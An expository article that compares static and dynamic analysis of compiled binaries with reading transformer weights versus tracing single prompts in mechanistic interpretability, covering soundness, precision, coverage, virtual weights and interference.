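# Static and dynamic analysis in binaries and neural networks: reading the weights versus tracing single inputs

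## What can be read and what can be run in a program and in a network

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, while dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs on particular inputs. Security researchers use both on software whose source code they lack, such as malware or an old program whose source nobody archived. People who study neural networks have a similar choice. They can directly examine a trained network's weights, the very large collection of numbers that make it up, or they can give the network one prompt and record what happens inside. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and since at least 2021 its practitioners have compared it to reverse engineering compiled software.

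### Binaries and their control flow

A programmer writes source code in which variables and functions have names and values have types. A compiler translates that code into a binary, a file of machine instructions for one kind of processor. The processor needs neither names nor types, so the compiler discards most of them. In *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested nine open-source disassemblers (tools that turn the bytes back into a list of instructions) on 3,788 binaries. They give the loss of names and types as one of the two main reasons disassembly is hard. The other is the complicated constructs that compilers use to make language features run fast. Many binaries are also "stripped", which means they lack even the symbol table that links function names to addresses.

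Even the boundaries between instructions are uncertain. On x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, instructions vary in length. *No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same bytes can therefore decode to different instructions depending on where the decoder starts.

An analyst tries to recover the control-flow graph from the instructions. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions with one entry and one exit, and its edges connect each block to the blocks that can execute next. Many edges are easy to find because the jump instruction contains its target address. An indirect jump takes its target from a register or a memory location, and the value there may not exist until the program runs.

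Suppose a program handles five commands, numbered 0 to 4, with a switch statement. The compiler may produce code that checks that the number is below five, uses it to look up an address in a table, and jumps to that address. The jump instruction does not list the five destinations, so an analyst has to find the table and infer its length from the check. *Efficient Binary-Level Coverage Analysis* (2020) describes this as the common way to compile a switch, and adds that compilers can split a long switch across several tables.

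Indirect calls are harder because one call instruction can reach different functions at different times. A sorting routine may receive the address of a comparison function as an argument, and a C++ program picks a method according to the object it is called on. *Disa* (2025) therefore sets the task as finding a set of possible targets for each call. Type information would narrow that set, but *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) points out that a stripped binary has no source-level types.

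Better tools will not fully solve the problem, because recovering the full graph is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every binary. Pang and colleagues found that disassembly which only follows control flow from known starting points can miss 49.35% of the code on average. Tools find much of the missed code with heuristics, such as searching for byte patterns that usually open a function, but these don't guarantee correct results. The alternative is to run the program and log where each indirect jump goes. Every edge in the log is real, but the log leaves out edges that the chosen inputs never trigger. Huang and colleagues note that if someone modifies a binary using a graph with a missing edge, the altered program works correctly until control reaches that edge, and then fails.

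### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. Each layer consists of an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions:

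```
h'     = h  + Attn(h)
h_next = h' + MLP(h')
```

Each transformer layer only adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Researchers can split the vector back into these contributions, which is a large part of why transformers are well suited to this kind of study.

Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the work of each head separates into two halves. With x for the matrix of residual-stream vectors, one column per position, and leaving out a scaling constant:

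```
A      = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)     where to look
output = W_O W_V x Aᵀ               what to copy
```

The query-key half compares the current position with each earlier one, and the softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The output-value half determines what the head adds to the residual stream for a given source token. Elhage and colleagues found an example of both in small models whose tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph", with a leading space, but splits the word into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. At the token "R", some heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" (the query-key half) and raise the probability that "alph" comes next (the output-value half).

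The MLP processes each position separately, computing W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are constants and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. In the original transformer, σ was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries after σ are the MLP's neurons, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

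### Weights and activations

All the matrices above are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors h, the attention pattern A and the neuron values are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. An analyst can therefore read the weights without choosing a prompt, but has to run the model on one to get activations. For example, the one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note in Anthropic's interpretability web series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, has 2.9 million weights. On any prompt, it computes a residual vector of 256 numbers at each of up to 1,024 positions.

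Attention blurs the division between what can be read from the weights and what requires a run. The matrices W_Q and W_K are fixed, but the attention pattern they produce depends on the tokens, much as the destination of an indirect jump depends on a value computed at run time. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that isolates this dependence, in which an attention-only model is run once to save its attention patterns and then again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. In such a model, the weights alone therefore give everything except where each head attends, and finding that takes either the prompt or a separate study of W_Q and W_K. MLP layers add a second dependence on the input, since the prompt also determines which neurons are above zero.

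Most interpretability methods use activations at some stage. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), however, a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper describes the task as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation, which is the distinction between static and dynamic analysis.

### Features, superposition and transcoders

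A table of activations, like a dump of a computer's memory, is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that stand for something recognisable. In word embeddings, for example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a rough gender direction. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Under the definition used by Barez and colleagues, a feature's activity must predict that the concept is present and must also be causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the feature changes behaviour to match.

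A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were active most of the time, but it stored more than two by letting them overlap when each was rarely active.

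Five features can share two dimensions effectively only if they seldom occur together. Suppose their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is switched on at strength 1. Reading along all five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and then applying a ReLU leaves only the correct feature, somewhat weakened. Now suppose two features 144 degrees apart are on at once. Each gives a reading of only 0.19, which the subtraction and ReLU reduce to zero, while the feature between them gives 0.62 and survives. The output then contains a feature that was off and neither of the two that were on.

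The toy networks demonstrably use superposition, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature, and methods that extract features can return interpretable ones even where there is no superposition.

One such method is the transcoder, a wide substitute for an MLP layer. It is trained to produce the MLP's output from the same input, with a penalty that keeps most of its features at zero on any given token. In the one-layer model with 256 residual dimensions, the transcoder has 4,096 features. One is active on Chinese text and raises the logits of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another is strongly active only on newlines within blocks of repeated declarations in program code.

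A cross-layer transcoder does the same for a whole stack of MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and report on the order of a hundred active features at each token position. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

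### Where the comparison with compiled code comes from

The usual reference for the comparison between programs and neural networks is Chris Olah's essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which sets it out in full. An earlier article on image classifiers that he co-wrote, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021), likens a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons to registers or variables. Surveys such as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still credit Olah with the comparison.

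| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses the table to argue for reading weights. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with input size, so nobody can learn what the network does by trying them all. A programmer reverse engineering a large binary has the same problem and gets around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of the program's behaviour on every input. The weights are also a finite description of the network's behaviour. Olah contrasts reading them with methods that explain a network only around a single input, which avoid the problem without solving it.

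Olah's argument depends on knowing what the activations at both ends of a weight stand for. Without that, the weight means little, just as an instruction that adds 5 to a variable means little to someone who does not know what the variable holds. In programs this is fairly easy to work out, since most bytes of memory hold one thing each. It is harder in networks where superposition occurs, and Olah accepts that networks whose neurons have several meanings are much harder to reverse engineer.

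The table leaves out a difference in how much of a program or network a single run uses. When a program runs, the processor skips every branch it does not take. In the switch statement, one of the five commands executes, and the code for the other four has no effect on the output. One run of a large program skips most of its code in this way, and a log of executed instructions separates the code that the run exercised from the rest. A standard transformer applies the same layers in the same order to every prompt, and each matrix multiplication uses every entry of the matrix. A log of the weights used would therefore be the same for a one-line greeting and a legal contract, and would not show how much of the network's behaviour the two prompts had exercised.

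In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, however, a router sends each token to only a few of many MLP blocks, so the weights of the other blocks are not used for that token. Even weights that are used can have no effect, because when a neuron or feature is at zero, its outgoing weights only multiply that zero. A network described in transcoder features looks much more like a program, since only about a hundred features out of millions are active at a given position, and one can check which of them a set of prompts has ever activated. But those features belong to the transcoders that replace the MLP blocks, and the original network has no corresponding list of parts that a prompt leaves unused.

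Reading a binary's code can give sound results, meaning results that hold for every possible input, but the analysis loses some precision because it may also list behaviours that cannot occur. Watching the program run shows only real behaviour, but coverage is limited to the behaviours those runs exercise. Does the same trade-off apply to reading a network's weights and tracing a single prompt with an attribution graph, which maps how active features contributed to one output? Which claims about the network can each method support?

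## Soundness, precision and coverage in binary analysis

Binary analysts can state the trade-off exactly by treating the answer to a question about a program as a set. Suppose they want to know where an indirect jump can go. Let T be the set of targets the jump reaches on at least one possible input, S the set a static analysis reports, and D the set an analyst observed in some collection of runs.

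```
soundness of S:        T ⊆ S            no possible target is missing
precision of S:        |S ∩ T| / |S|    share of reported targets that are possible
exact result:          S = T
observed runs:         D ⊆ T            every observed target is possible
coverage of the runs:  |D| / |T|        share of possible targets observed
```

The sets could instead contain the functions a call can reach or the values a register can hold. Some analyses return a statement about the program instead of a list. Such a statement is sound if it is true on every input, and a less precise analysis returns a weaker statement. *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of its argument. A conservative analysis might report only that the function returns a non-negative value, or even only that it returns a number. Both reports are sound, but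 the second is of little use.

Other authors use these words differently. Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and Marastoni, in *Formal framework for reasoning about the precision of dynamic analysis*, call a dynamic analysis precise when it misses nothing, which corresponds to D = T. According to Smaragdakis (2016), people typically call a dynamic bug finder sound if it warns only of real bugs, but a static one sound if it catches every bug.

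### Why sound analyses report too much

The undecidability of control-flow recovery is one case of a general limit. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. If an indirect jump to address A is added to the end of a program P that needs no input, the jump reaches A only if P finishes. An analysis that always returned the exact set of jump targets would therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. So an analysis that always produces an answer must sometimes leave out a real target or include an impossible one, and a sound analysis may only include impossible ones.

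Real computers have finite memory, which removes the obstacle in principle but makes little practical difference, because a single megabyte has about 2^8,000,000 possible states.

Most static analyses of binaries rely on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. The analysis works through the program's instructions, but its variables hold descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Nguyen, Priyadarshan and Sekar (2024), in *Scalable, Sound, and Accurate Jump Table Analysis*, explain the method with the rule of signs, where the description of a number is just its sign:

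| x | y | x + y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | positive |
| positive | negative | unknown | negative |
| negative | positive | unknown | negative |
| negative | negative | negative | positive |

"Unknown" stands for every possible value. If the analysis cannot determine which branch the program will take, it follows both and merges their descriptions of each variable where the branches rejoin. The result is sound if each description includes every value the variable can have in a real execution.

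Suppose a program has checked that a and b are both positive. If it then divides by a × b, the rule of signs proves that the divisor is never zero. If it divides by a − b, the rule gives "unknown" for the sum of a positive and a negative number, so the analysis warns of a possible division by zero. It does so even if an earlier check ensured that a is always larger than b, because signs don't show which of two positive numbers is larger. A more detailed description could, but it would take more time and memory. At the other extreme, Nguyen and colleagues note that an analysis that returns "unknown" for every variable is trivially sound.

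### A jump with three targets

An example program reads a one-letter command and sets a register to 0 for "open", 8 for "save" or 24 for "quit". It rejects all other letters. It then uses the register as an offset into a table of eight-byte addresses and jumps to the address it finds there. The entry at offset 16 is for a command that the developers disabled, so the possible offsets are T = {0, 8, 24}.

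An analyst might describe the register with a strided interval, which has a lower bound, an upper bound and a step. The analysis starts with 0 from the "open" branch. Merging in 8 gives the interval from 0 to 8 in steps of 8. Merging in 24 raises the upper bound to 24, and the step stays at 8 because 8 divides both gaps. The interval now represents S = {0, 8, 16, 24}. This result is sound, but one of the four offsets, 16, is spurious, so the precision is 3/4.

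Suppose the analyst instead runs the program twice, once to open a file and once to save it. The log shows D = {0, 8}. Both offsets are real, but the log misses 24, so coverage is 2/3.

| Method | Offsets | Spurious | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval | every whole number from 0 to 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Strided interval | 0, 8, 16, 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Finite set of up to three values | 0, 8, 24 | 0 | 0 |
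| Two runs | 0, 8 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who modifies the binary on the basis of the strided interval also has to preserve the disabled command, which wastes effort but breaks nothing. If they rely on the two runs instead, the modified program may crash when the user quits.

Spurious targets can do more harm when later steps of the analysis build on them. Bardin, Herrmann and Védrine (2011) note in *Refinement-based CFG Reconstruction from Unstructured Programs* that jump targets need not be evenly spaced, because the compiler often assigns their addresses arbitrarily. If the targets are 1355, 1356 and 2126, the smallest interval containing them has 772 addresses, of which 769 are false targets. Adding a step size does not help, because 1355 and 1356 are adjacent.

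The paper also shows how one false target can ruin the whole result. In its example, a program computes x mod 3, adds 1, multiplies by 10, and jumps to the resulting address. The only real targets are 10, 20 and 30, but a plain interval includes all 21 addresses from 10 to 30. No execution reaches address 11, but it contains an instruction that jumps back to the multiplication step. The analysis treats this instruction as reachable and carries the value 11 back to that step. When a range keeps growing, the analysis replaces it with "unknown" to make sure that the analysis eventually stops. This makes x unknown, so the jump could apparently go anywhere.

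Bardin and colleagues avoid this by storing explicit finite sets of values. Keeping large sets everywhere takes a lot of computation, so their procedure begins with a size limit of zero at every point in the program. Whenever a jump target is unknown, the procedure traces the loss of precision back to its origin, raises the limit there, and starts again. A limit of three is enough for the example. If the user sets the maximum below three, the procedure reports failure instead of returning a set of targets.

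### Ernst's argument that the two are duals

Ernst argues that static and dynamic analysis both directly examine only a subset of a program's executions, and that they differ in how they choose it. A dynamic analysis examines the executions in its test suite, while a static analysis examines executions of a certain kind. One popular static abstraction covers only executions that go through each loop at most once. Another covers in detail only executions whose data structures have pointer chains up to some fixed length. Both kinds of analysis then generalise to the remaining executions, and Ernst considers this step the source of unsoundness in dynamic analysis and of imprecision in static analysis.

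With unlimited resources, neither static nor dynamic analysis would have to generalise. A dynamic analysis that ran the program on every possible input in every possible environment would be sound because it would cover every execution. A static analysis that tracked the full state of every execution would be perfectly precise. Ernst therefore treats test selection and abstraction as ways to save effort on methods that would work perfectly in theory.

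The exhaustive version is feasible for very small inputs. If the command in the example is one byte long and nothing else affects the jump, 256 runs establish T exactly. A 100-byte input would require more than 10^240 runs.

An analysis must also handle the executions it has not considered. It can treat them pessimistically and assume that they might do anything, or optimistically, which often means ignoring them. Ernst mentions this choice in a parenthesis as orthogonal to his main point, but for anyone who needs a sound result, it matters more than how the analysis chose which executions to consider. After the two runs in the example, an optimistic analyst concludes that the only offsets are 0 and 8. A pessimistic analyst concludes that 0 and 8 are possible and rules nothing out, which is sound but of little use. To rule out an offset of 5, the pessimistic analyst needs a reason that also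 applies to runs nobody has made, and that reason has to come from the code. A static analysis can also be unsound, for example if it goes through each loop at most once and ignores longer executions.

Ernst's case for duality is stronger where it concerns technique. Purify and LCLint both detect, among other things, the use of uninitialised memory. Purify records the state of each byte of memory in a two-bit code and checks that state at every access while the program runs. LCLint checks the same conditions by reasoning over the source code, with the help of annotations from the programmer. Ernst describes their rules and states as essentially identical, but the two tools support different conclusions. A warning from Purify concerns an access that took place, but a clean run does not show that the next run will be clean.

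### What practical tools do

Many static analysis tools are not sound, although static analysis is usually described as sound and dynamic analysis as precise. Disassemblers are a clear example. In the study discussed in the previous section, Pang and colleagues read the source code of disassemblers and separated the heuristics from algorithms with some guarantee of correctness.

The researchers built the test binaries themselves so that they would know the right answers. They used three compilers, several optimisation levels and two processor architectures, on Linux and Windows. For the Linux programs, they modified the compilers and the linker to record every instruction, function and jump table. For the Windows programs, they combined compiler options, debugging information and some manual analysis. They could then compare each tool's output with T, which an analyst of an unknown binary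 cannot do. They also switched off individual heuristics to measure how much each one contributed.

Heuristics were responsible for 49% of the instructions that the tools recovered and 17% of the function entries. Most of the strategies that found more also introduced more errors:

| Strategy | What it finds | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow control flow only | about 51% of instructions in three of the tools, at most 10% in a fourth | almost no false instructions |
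| Decode all code regions from start to end | over 99.9% of instructions on average | precision of about 85% on the worst binaries, where the tool decodes data as code |
| Search for patterns that usually open a function | 17% more functions | average precision of 78% |
| Treat the start of each leftover code region as a function | 23% more functions | precision falls by 27% |
| Accept pointers at unaligned addresses | about 600 more pointers | over 50,000 false pointers |

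These static tools are neither sound nor exact, because they miss real instructions and report false ones. Some omissions come from engineering limits in how the tools handle jumps and calls. For example, radare2 discards any jump table with more than 512 entries, and so missed 2,435 tables in the test set. Ghidra, a disassembler from the US National Security Agency, reported targets for 88,078 indirect calls, but only one target for 87,947 of them. Pang and colleagues call these sets of targets incomplete.

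Indirect calls can be handled soundly. Nguyen and colleagues explain that every valid function pointer appears as a constant in the code or read-only data, so scanning for these constants gives a superset of the possible targets. The scan alone gives every indirect call the same long list, which illustrates why a tool for human readers might show only one likely target.

Pang and colleagues tested tool versions released between 2014 and 2020 on binaries that had not been deliberately obfuscated, so their figures don't cover malware or current versions of the tools. More recent work has reduced the trade-off between soundness and precision, particularly for jump tables. Nguyen and colleagues follow all paths through a function and track how it computes the jump address, instead of matching compiler-specific patterns. They report a miss rate 35 times lower than the best earlier technique's,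 with 2% false positives.

A sound analysis should have no misses. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of their misses to functions that the disassembler had not found, so the jump-table analysis never ran on them. The soundness of such an analysis therefore depends on whether it receives all the code.

Tools that analyse source code make similar compromises. In a 2015 manifesto, ten researchers in program analysis wrote that every realistic whole-program tool they knew of made unsound choices on purpose (Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues, *In Defense of Soundiness*). Such tools usually have a sound core, which covers all possible behaviours of the most common language features, but they ignore some behaviours of a few difficult features. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs text as code. A sound analysis would have to assume that the text could do anything, and the result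 would be too imprecise to use. A practical analysis may instead assume that `eval` does nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance.

The manifesto introduces the word "soundy" for analyses that are mostly sound, with specific and well-identified unsound choices. According to the manifesto, authors should state those choices and measure their effect, for instance by comparing the results with what programs do when they run. Many disassemblers would not meet this standard, because Pang and colleagues had to read source code to find out which shortcuts the tools took. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, describe their work as the first systematic attempt to measure such choices in one analyser. They list the benefits designers hope for, including speed, automation and fewer false alarms.

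The manifesto's claim rests on its authors' knowledge of the field rather than a survey. It excludes modular analyses, such as type systems, which check parts of a program separately. Sound tools exist for restricted settings, but Smaragdakis notes that an analysis sound for a simplified model of a language is typically unsound for the full language.

Dynamic analysis can also lead to false conclusions when analysts generalise from their logs. If every file in a test suite is smaller than one megabyte, the variable that holds the file size never exceeds a million, and an automatic tool might wrongly report this as a rule of the program, even though the log records the runs correctly. Ernst observes that it can be hard to tell whether such a pattern comes from the program or only from the tests.

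### What coverage metrics measure

Analysts use coverage metrics to judge how thorough a set of runs is. They usually cannot calculate |D| / |T|, because T is unknown, so tools instead report the share of code units, such as basic blocks, that the runs executed. This figure depends on how well the tool has recovered the program's structure. In the jump example, a tool that lists four targets when there are only three reports 50% coverage after two runs, although the true figure is 67%. A third run that quits raises the reported figure to 75%, and no further run can increase it. If the tool misses code, the total is too small and the reported coverage is too high.

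Errors in the control-flow graph can even lead a tool to count a block that never ran. *Efficient Binary-Level Coverage Analysis* describes bcov, which saves time by recording only some blocks and using static analysis to infer which others ran. On average, it has to record only 46% of blocks to identify all those that a run executed. If every path to block C in the graph goes through block A, bcov infers that a run that reached C also executed A. But if the graph lacks an edge that lets a run reach C without passing through A, bcov can count A when it never ran.

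Tests with high coverage by one metric can also miss the behaviour in question. If a function consists of the single line `return 100 / (x - 7)`, one run with x = 3 executes every instruction and gives 100% block coverage, but the function crashes when x = 7. Low coverage is easier to interpret, since it identifies code that no run has tested.

Dalla Preda and colleagues group together all executions that look the same with respect to the question being asked. A set of runs is sufficient to cover the program if it includes at least one execution from each group. For example, suppose a program executes one block when x is below 50, another when x is between 50 and 100, and a third when x is above 100. Three runs, one for each range of x, are enough to find out which blocks can execute.

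The number of runs needed therefore depends on the question as well as the program. In another of their examples, a loop adds up the numbers from x to 49, and the question is how large x becomes inside the loop. The answer is 49 every time, so a single run is enough. They then rewrite the program to multiply x by a number n, which depends on the input, and divide by n at the end. The new program gives the same results, but the largest value of x inside the loop now varies with n, so a complete answer requires a run for each possible n.

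A coverage metric can guarantee a complete answer only if it distinguishes all executions that differ in ways relevant to the question. Statement coverage records only which instructions ran. Stricter metrics also record which control-flow edges the runs followed, how often, and in what order. AFL, a widely used program that generates inputs to find crashes, counts how often a run follows each edge but groups the counts into ranges such as 4 to 7 and 8 to 15. Covering every complete sequence of instructions is infeasible in practice, and Dalla Preda and colleagues know of no tool that requires it.

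Developers who want to protect their code from reverse engineering can exploit the weaknesses of static and dynamic analysis separately. They can hinder static analysis by inserting a condition that is always true but hard to recognise as such. The analysis then has to include the false branch, while a log of actual runs is unaffected. To hinder dynamic analysis, they can replace one path with several equivalent ones and let the input determine which of them executes, so that an analyst needs more runs to see all of the program's code. Dalla Preda and colleagues illustrate this second technique with a small program that has two paths before the change and four afterwards.

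### Four premises

The contrast between static and dynamic analysis of binaries rests on four premises, each of which can also be tested on neural networks:

1. Static results hold for all inputs, provided that the analysis is sound and has received all the code (T ⊆ S).
2. Static results include much that never happens (S contains many behaviours outside T).
3. Dynamic results are exact for the runs that took place (D ⊆ T).
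4. Dynamic results are silent about behaviour that did not occur in those runs (the part of T outside D).

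## Reading a network's weights without running it

An analyst with a copy of a neural network's weights can start calculating without disassembling anything, because the architecture determines which layer each number belongs to and what the network multiplies it by. Most of the useful calculations multiply one matrix by another. Because the residual stream only carries information, the product of a matrix that writes to it and a matrix that later reads from it describes the writing component's direct effect on the reading component for any prompt.

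### Products of weight matrices

Elhage and colleagues set out this method for attention heads in 2021. Each half of a head's work reduces to a single product:

```
W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K    attention score between positions i and j:     x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
W_OV = W_O W_V     what the head adds if it attends only to j:    W_OV x_j
```

Multiplying W_OV by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. In the "Ralph" example, one entry is how much a head would raise the logit of "alph" if it attended only to " Ralph". A similar table for W_QK gives the attention score between any two tokens. Both tables assume that the residual stream contains only token embeddings, which is roughly true only before the first layer has added anything.

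At later layers, a head also reads what earlier heads have written, and it can use that in three ways. With W_OV′ for the earlier head:

```
W_QK  W_OV′    changes what the later head finds at other positions    (K-composition)
W_QKᵀ W_OV′    changes what it looks for                               (Q-composition)
W_OV  W_OV′    changes what it copies                                  (V-composition)
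```

Induction heads depend on K-composition. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. An earlier head first adds information to each position about the token just before it. The induction head then uses this information in its keys to attend to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

Elhage and colleagues measured such connections by hand, for a few heads in small models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied the same score to every possible pair of components in seven language models, including their MLP neurons:

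```
C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)
```

W is the matrix of the component that writes, R is the matrix of the component that reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero if R maps everything W writes to zero. For two matrices with random orientations in a stream of d dimensions, C² averages 1/d. Scoring the 130 billion pairs in the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

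Between 70% and 89% of the head pairs in each model scored more than two standard deviations from the random average, some above it and some below. In untrained networks, only 2–3% did so on either side. Training therefore leaves a clear pattern in the weights, but one too dense to use as a wiring diagram. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, almost half of the head pairs scored well above chance. Wang kept only the links that stood out from others of the same kind and length, which left 1,051 of 28,512.

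One cluster in the resulting graph contained 30 heads, including all five of the model's known induction heads. The strongest K-composition link to each of those five came from the same head, which attends to the previous token. Wang then ran the model on random token sequences that each appeared twice, and replaced the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages. The model lost 94.7% of the advantage it normally has on the second copy, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of heads from the same layers. Removing the five induction heads alone eliminated 60.8% of the advantage. Wang had therefore used the weights to identify a group that includes useful heads with little effect individually.

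Wang tested this cluster because its function was already known from experiments that ran the model. The functions of the other clusters are still unknown. Wang also cautions that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic", since two components can have closely aligned weights without exchanging anything on a given input.

### The virtual weight between two features

Transcoder features are easier to interpret than heads or neurons with several functions, and the same kind of product connects them. Suppose a source feature s reads from the stream at layer p and a target feature t reads from it at a later layer q. Let d_s^ℓ be the decoder vector that s adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and let e_t be the encoder vector, the direction in which t reads. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between them as an inner product:

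```
V_st = ⟨ d_s^p + d_s^(p+1) + … + d_s^(q−1) , e_t ⟩
```

The sum stops at layer q−1 because t reads the stream before the MLP at layer q has written to it. If s has activity z at some token, the direct path adds z × V_st to the input of t at that token. V_st is the same on every prompt.

Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the prompt. The factor is positive and applies equally to all of t's inputs, so it changes the size of a contribution but not its sign.

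The complete table of virtual weights for a transcoder with 30 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, covers roughly 400 trillion pairs in which one feature comes before the other.

### Interference

Almost none of these virtual weights is exactly zero, even between unrelated features. When directions outnumber dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, so some pairs have a nonzero inner product, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls interference.

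For example, suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, which stand for French text, chess notation and tax forms. No document ever contains more than one of them. The network spaces the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If each feature reads in the same direction as it writes, the virtual weights are:

| | read by French | read by chess | read by tax |
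|---|---|---|---|
| **written by French** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **written by chess** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **written by tax** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The table's negative connection from chess notation to French serves no purpose in the network, though taken literally it means that chess notation suppresses French. The chess feature is active only when the French feature would be off anyway, and a ReLU turns the resulting reading of −0.5 into zero. With a third dimension, all six values of −0.5 could be zero. As with the five features in the earlier toy network, the overlap would matter only if two of the features occurred together.

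A better arrangement would not remove the problem. The squared inner products of n unit vectors in d dimensions, counting each vector with itself, add up to at least n²/d. For three vectors in two dimensions, the total is at least 4.5. The vectors paired with themselves account for 3, which leaves at least 1.5 for the six ordered pairs of different vectors, so their inner products have a typical size of at least 0.5. For 4,096 unit vectors in 256 dimensions, as in the one-layer model described earlier, the typical size is at least 0.06.

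The note on that model in the Transformer Circuits Thread defines an interference weight as a direct connection between interpretable parts, where the connection is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. By this definition, every −0.5 in the table is an interference weight.

In a toy network, researchers can tell which weights are useful because they chose the task. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them unchanged, so the only useful connections were from each feature to itself. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the remaining weights in the first network were unrelated to those in the second.

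Size separated real weights from interference fairly well in that network, but less well in a harder one, where 128 features passed through 16 dimensions and had to influence one another in a randomly chosen pattern. In the harder network, real and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues report the same overlap in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They describe their note as very preliminary.

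*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a virtual weight includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with the source or target feature. This can make a real connection look weaker or stronger than it is, which the paper gives as a reason to decompose the weights directly.

### Large weights that go unused

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer research model. They took a feature that makes the model name a game and listed its largest virtual weights. A few made sense, such as those connecting it to a similar feature and to one for Ultimate frisbee. Many of the others connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

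They then examined all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text, and counted a virtual weight as unused if its two features were never active together. Most of the smallest weights were unused, and a significant proportion of the extremely large positive ones, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused. The note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports this finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the conclusion in the appendix it cites is about the 18-layer model.

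Two features can fail to appear together for other reasons. A strong negative weight may keep the target off whenever the source is on, in which case the weight has a real effect. Rare combinations may also be missing from the sample. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive of interference but not conclusive.

These findings support premise 2, that static results include much that never happens. If S is the set of all feature pairs with a nonzero virtual weight, it contains nearly every pair, and many of them had no effect on any of the text. Strong alignment in the weights is still informative. Wang found that the activity of closely aligned neuron pairs in GPT-2 small had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

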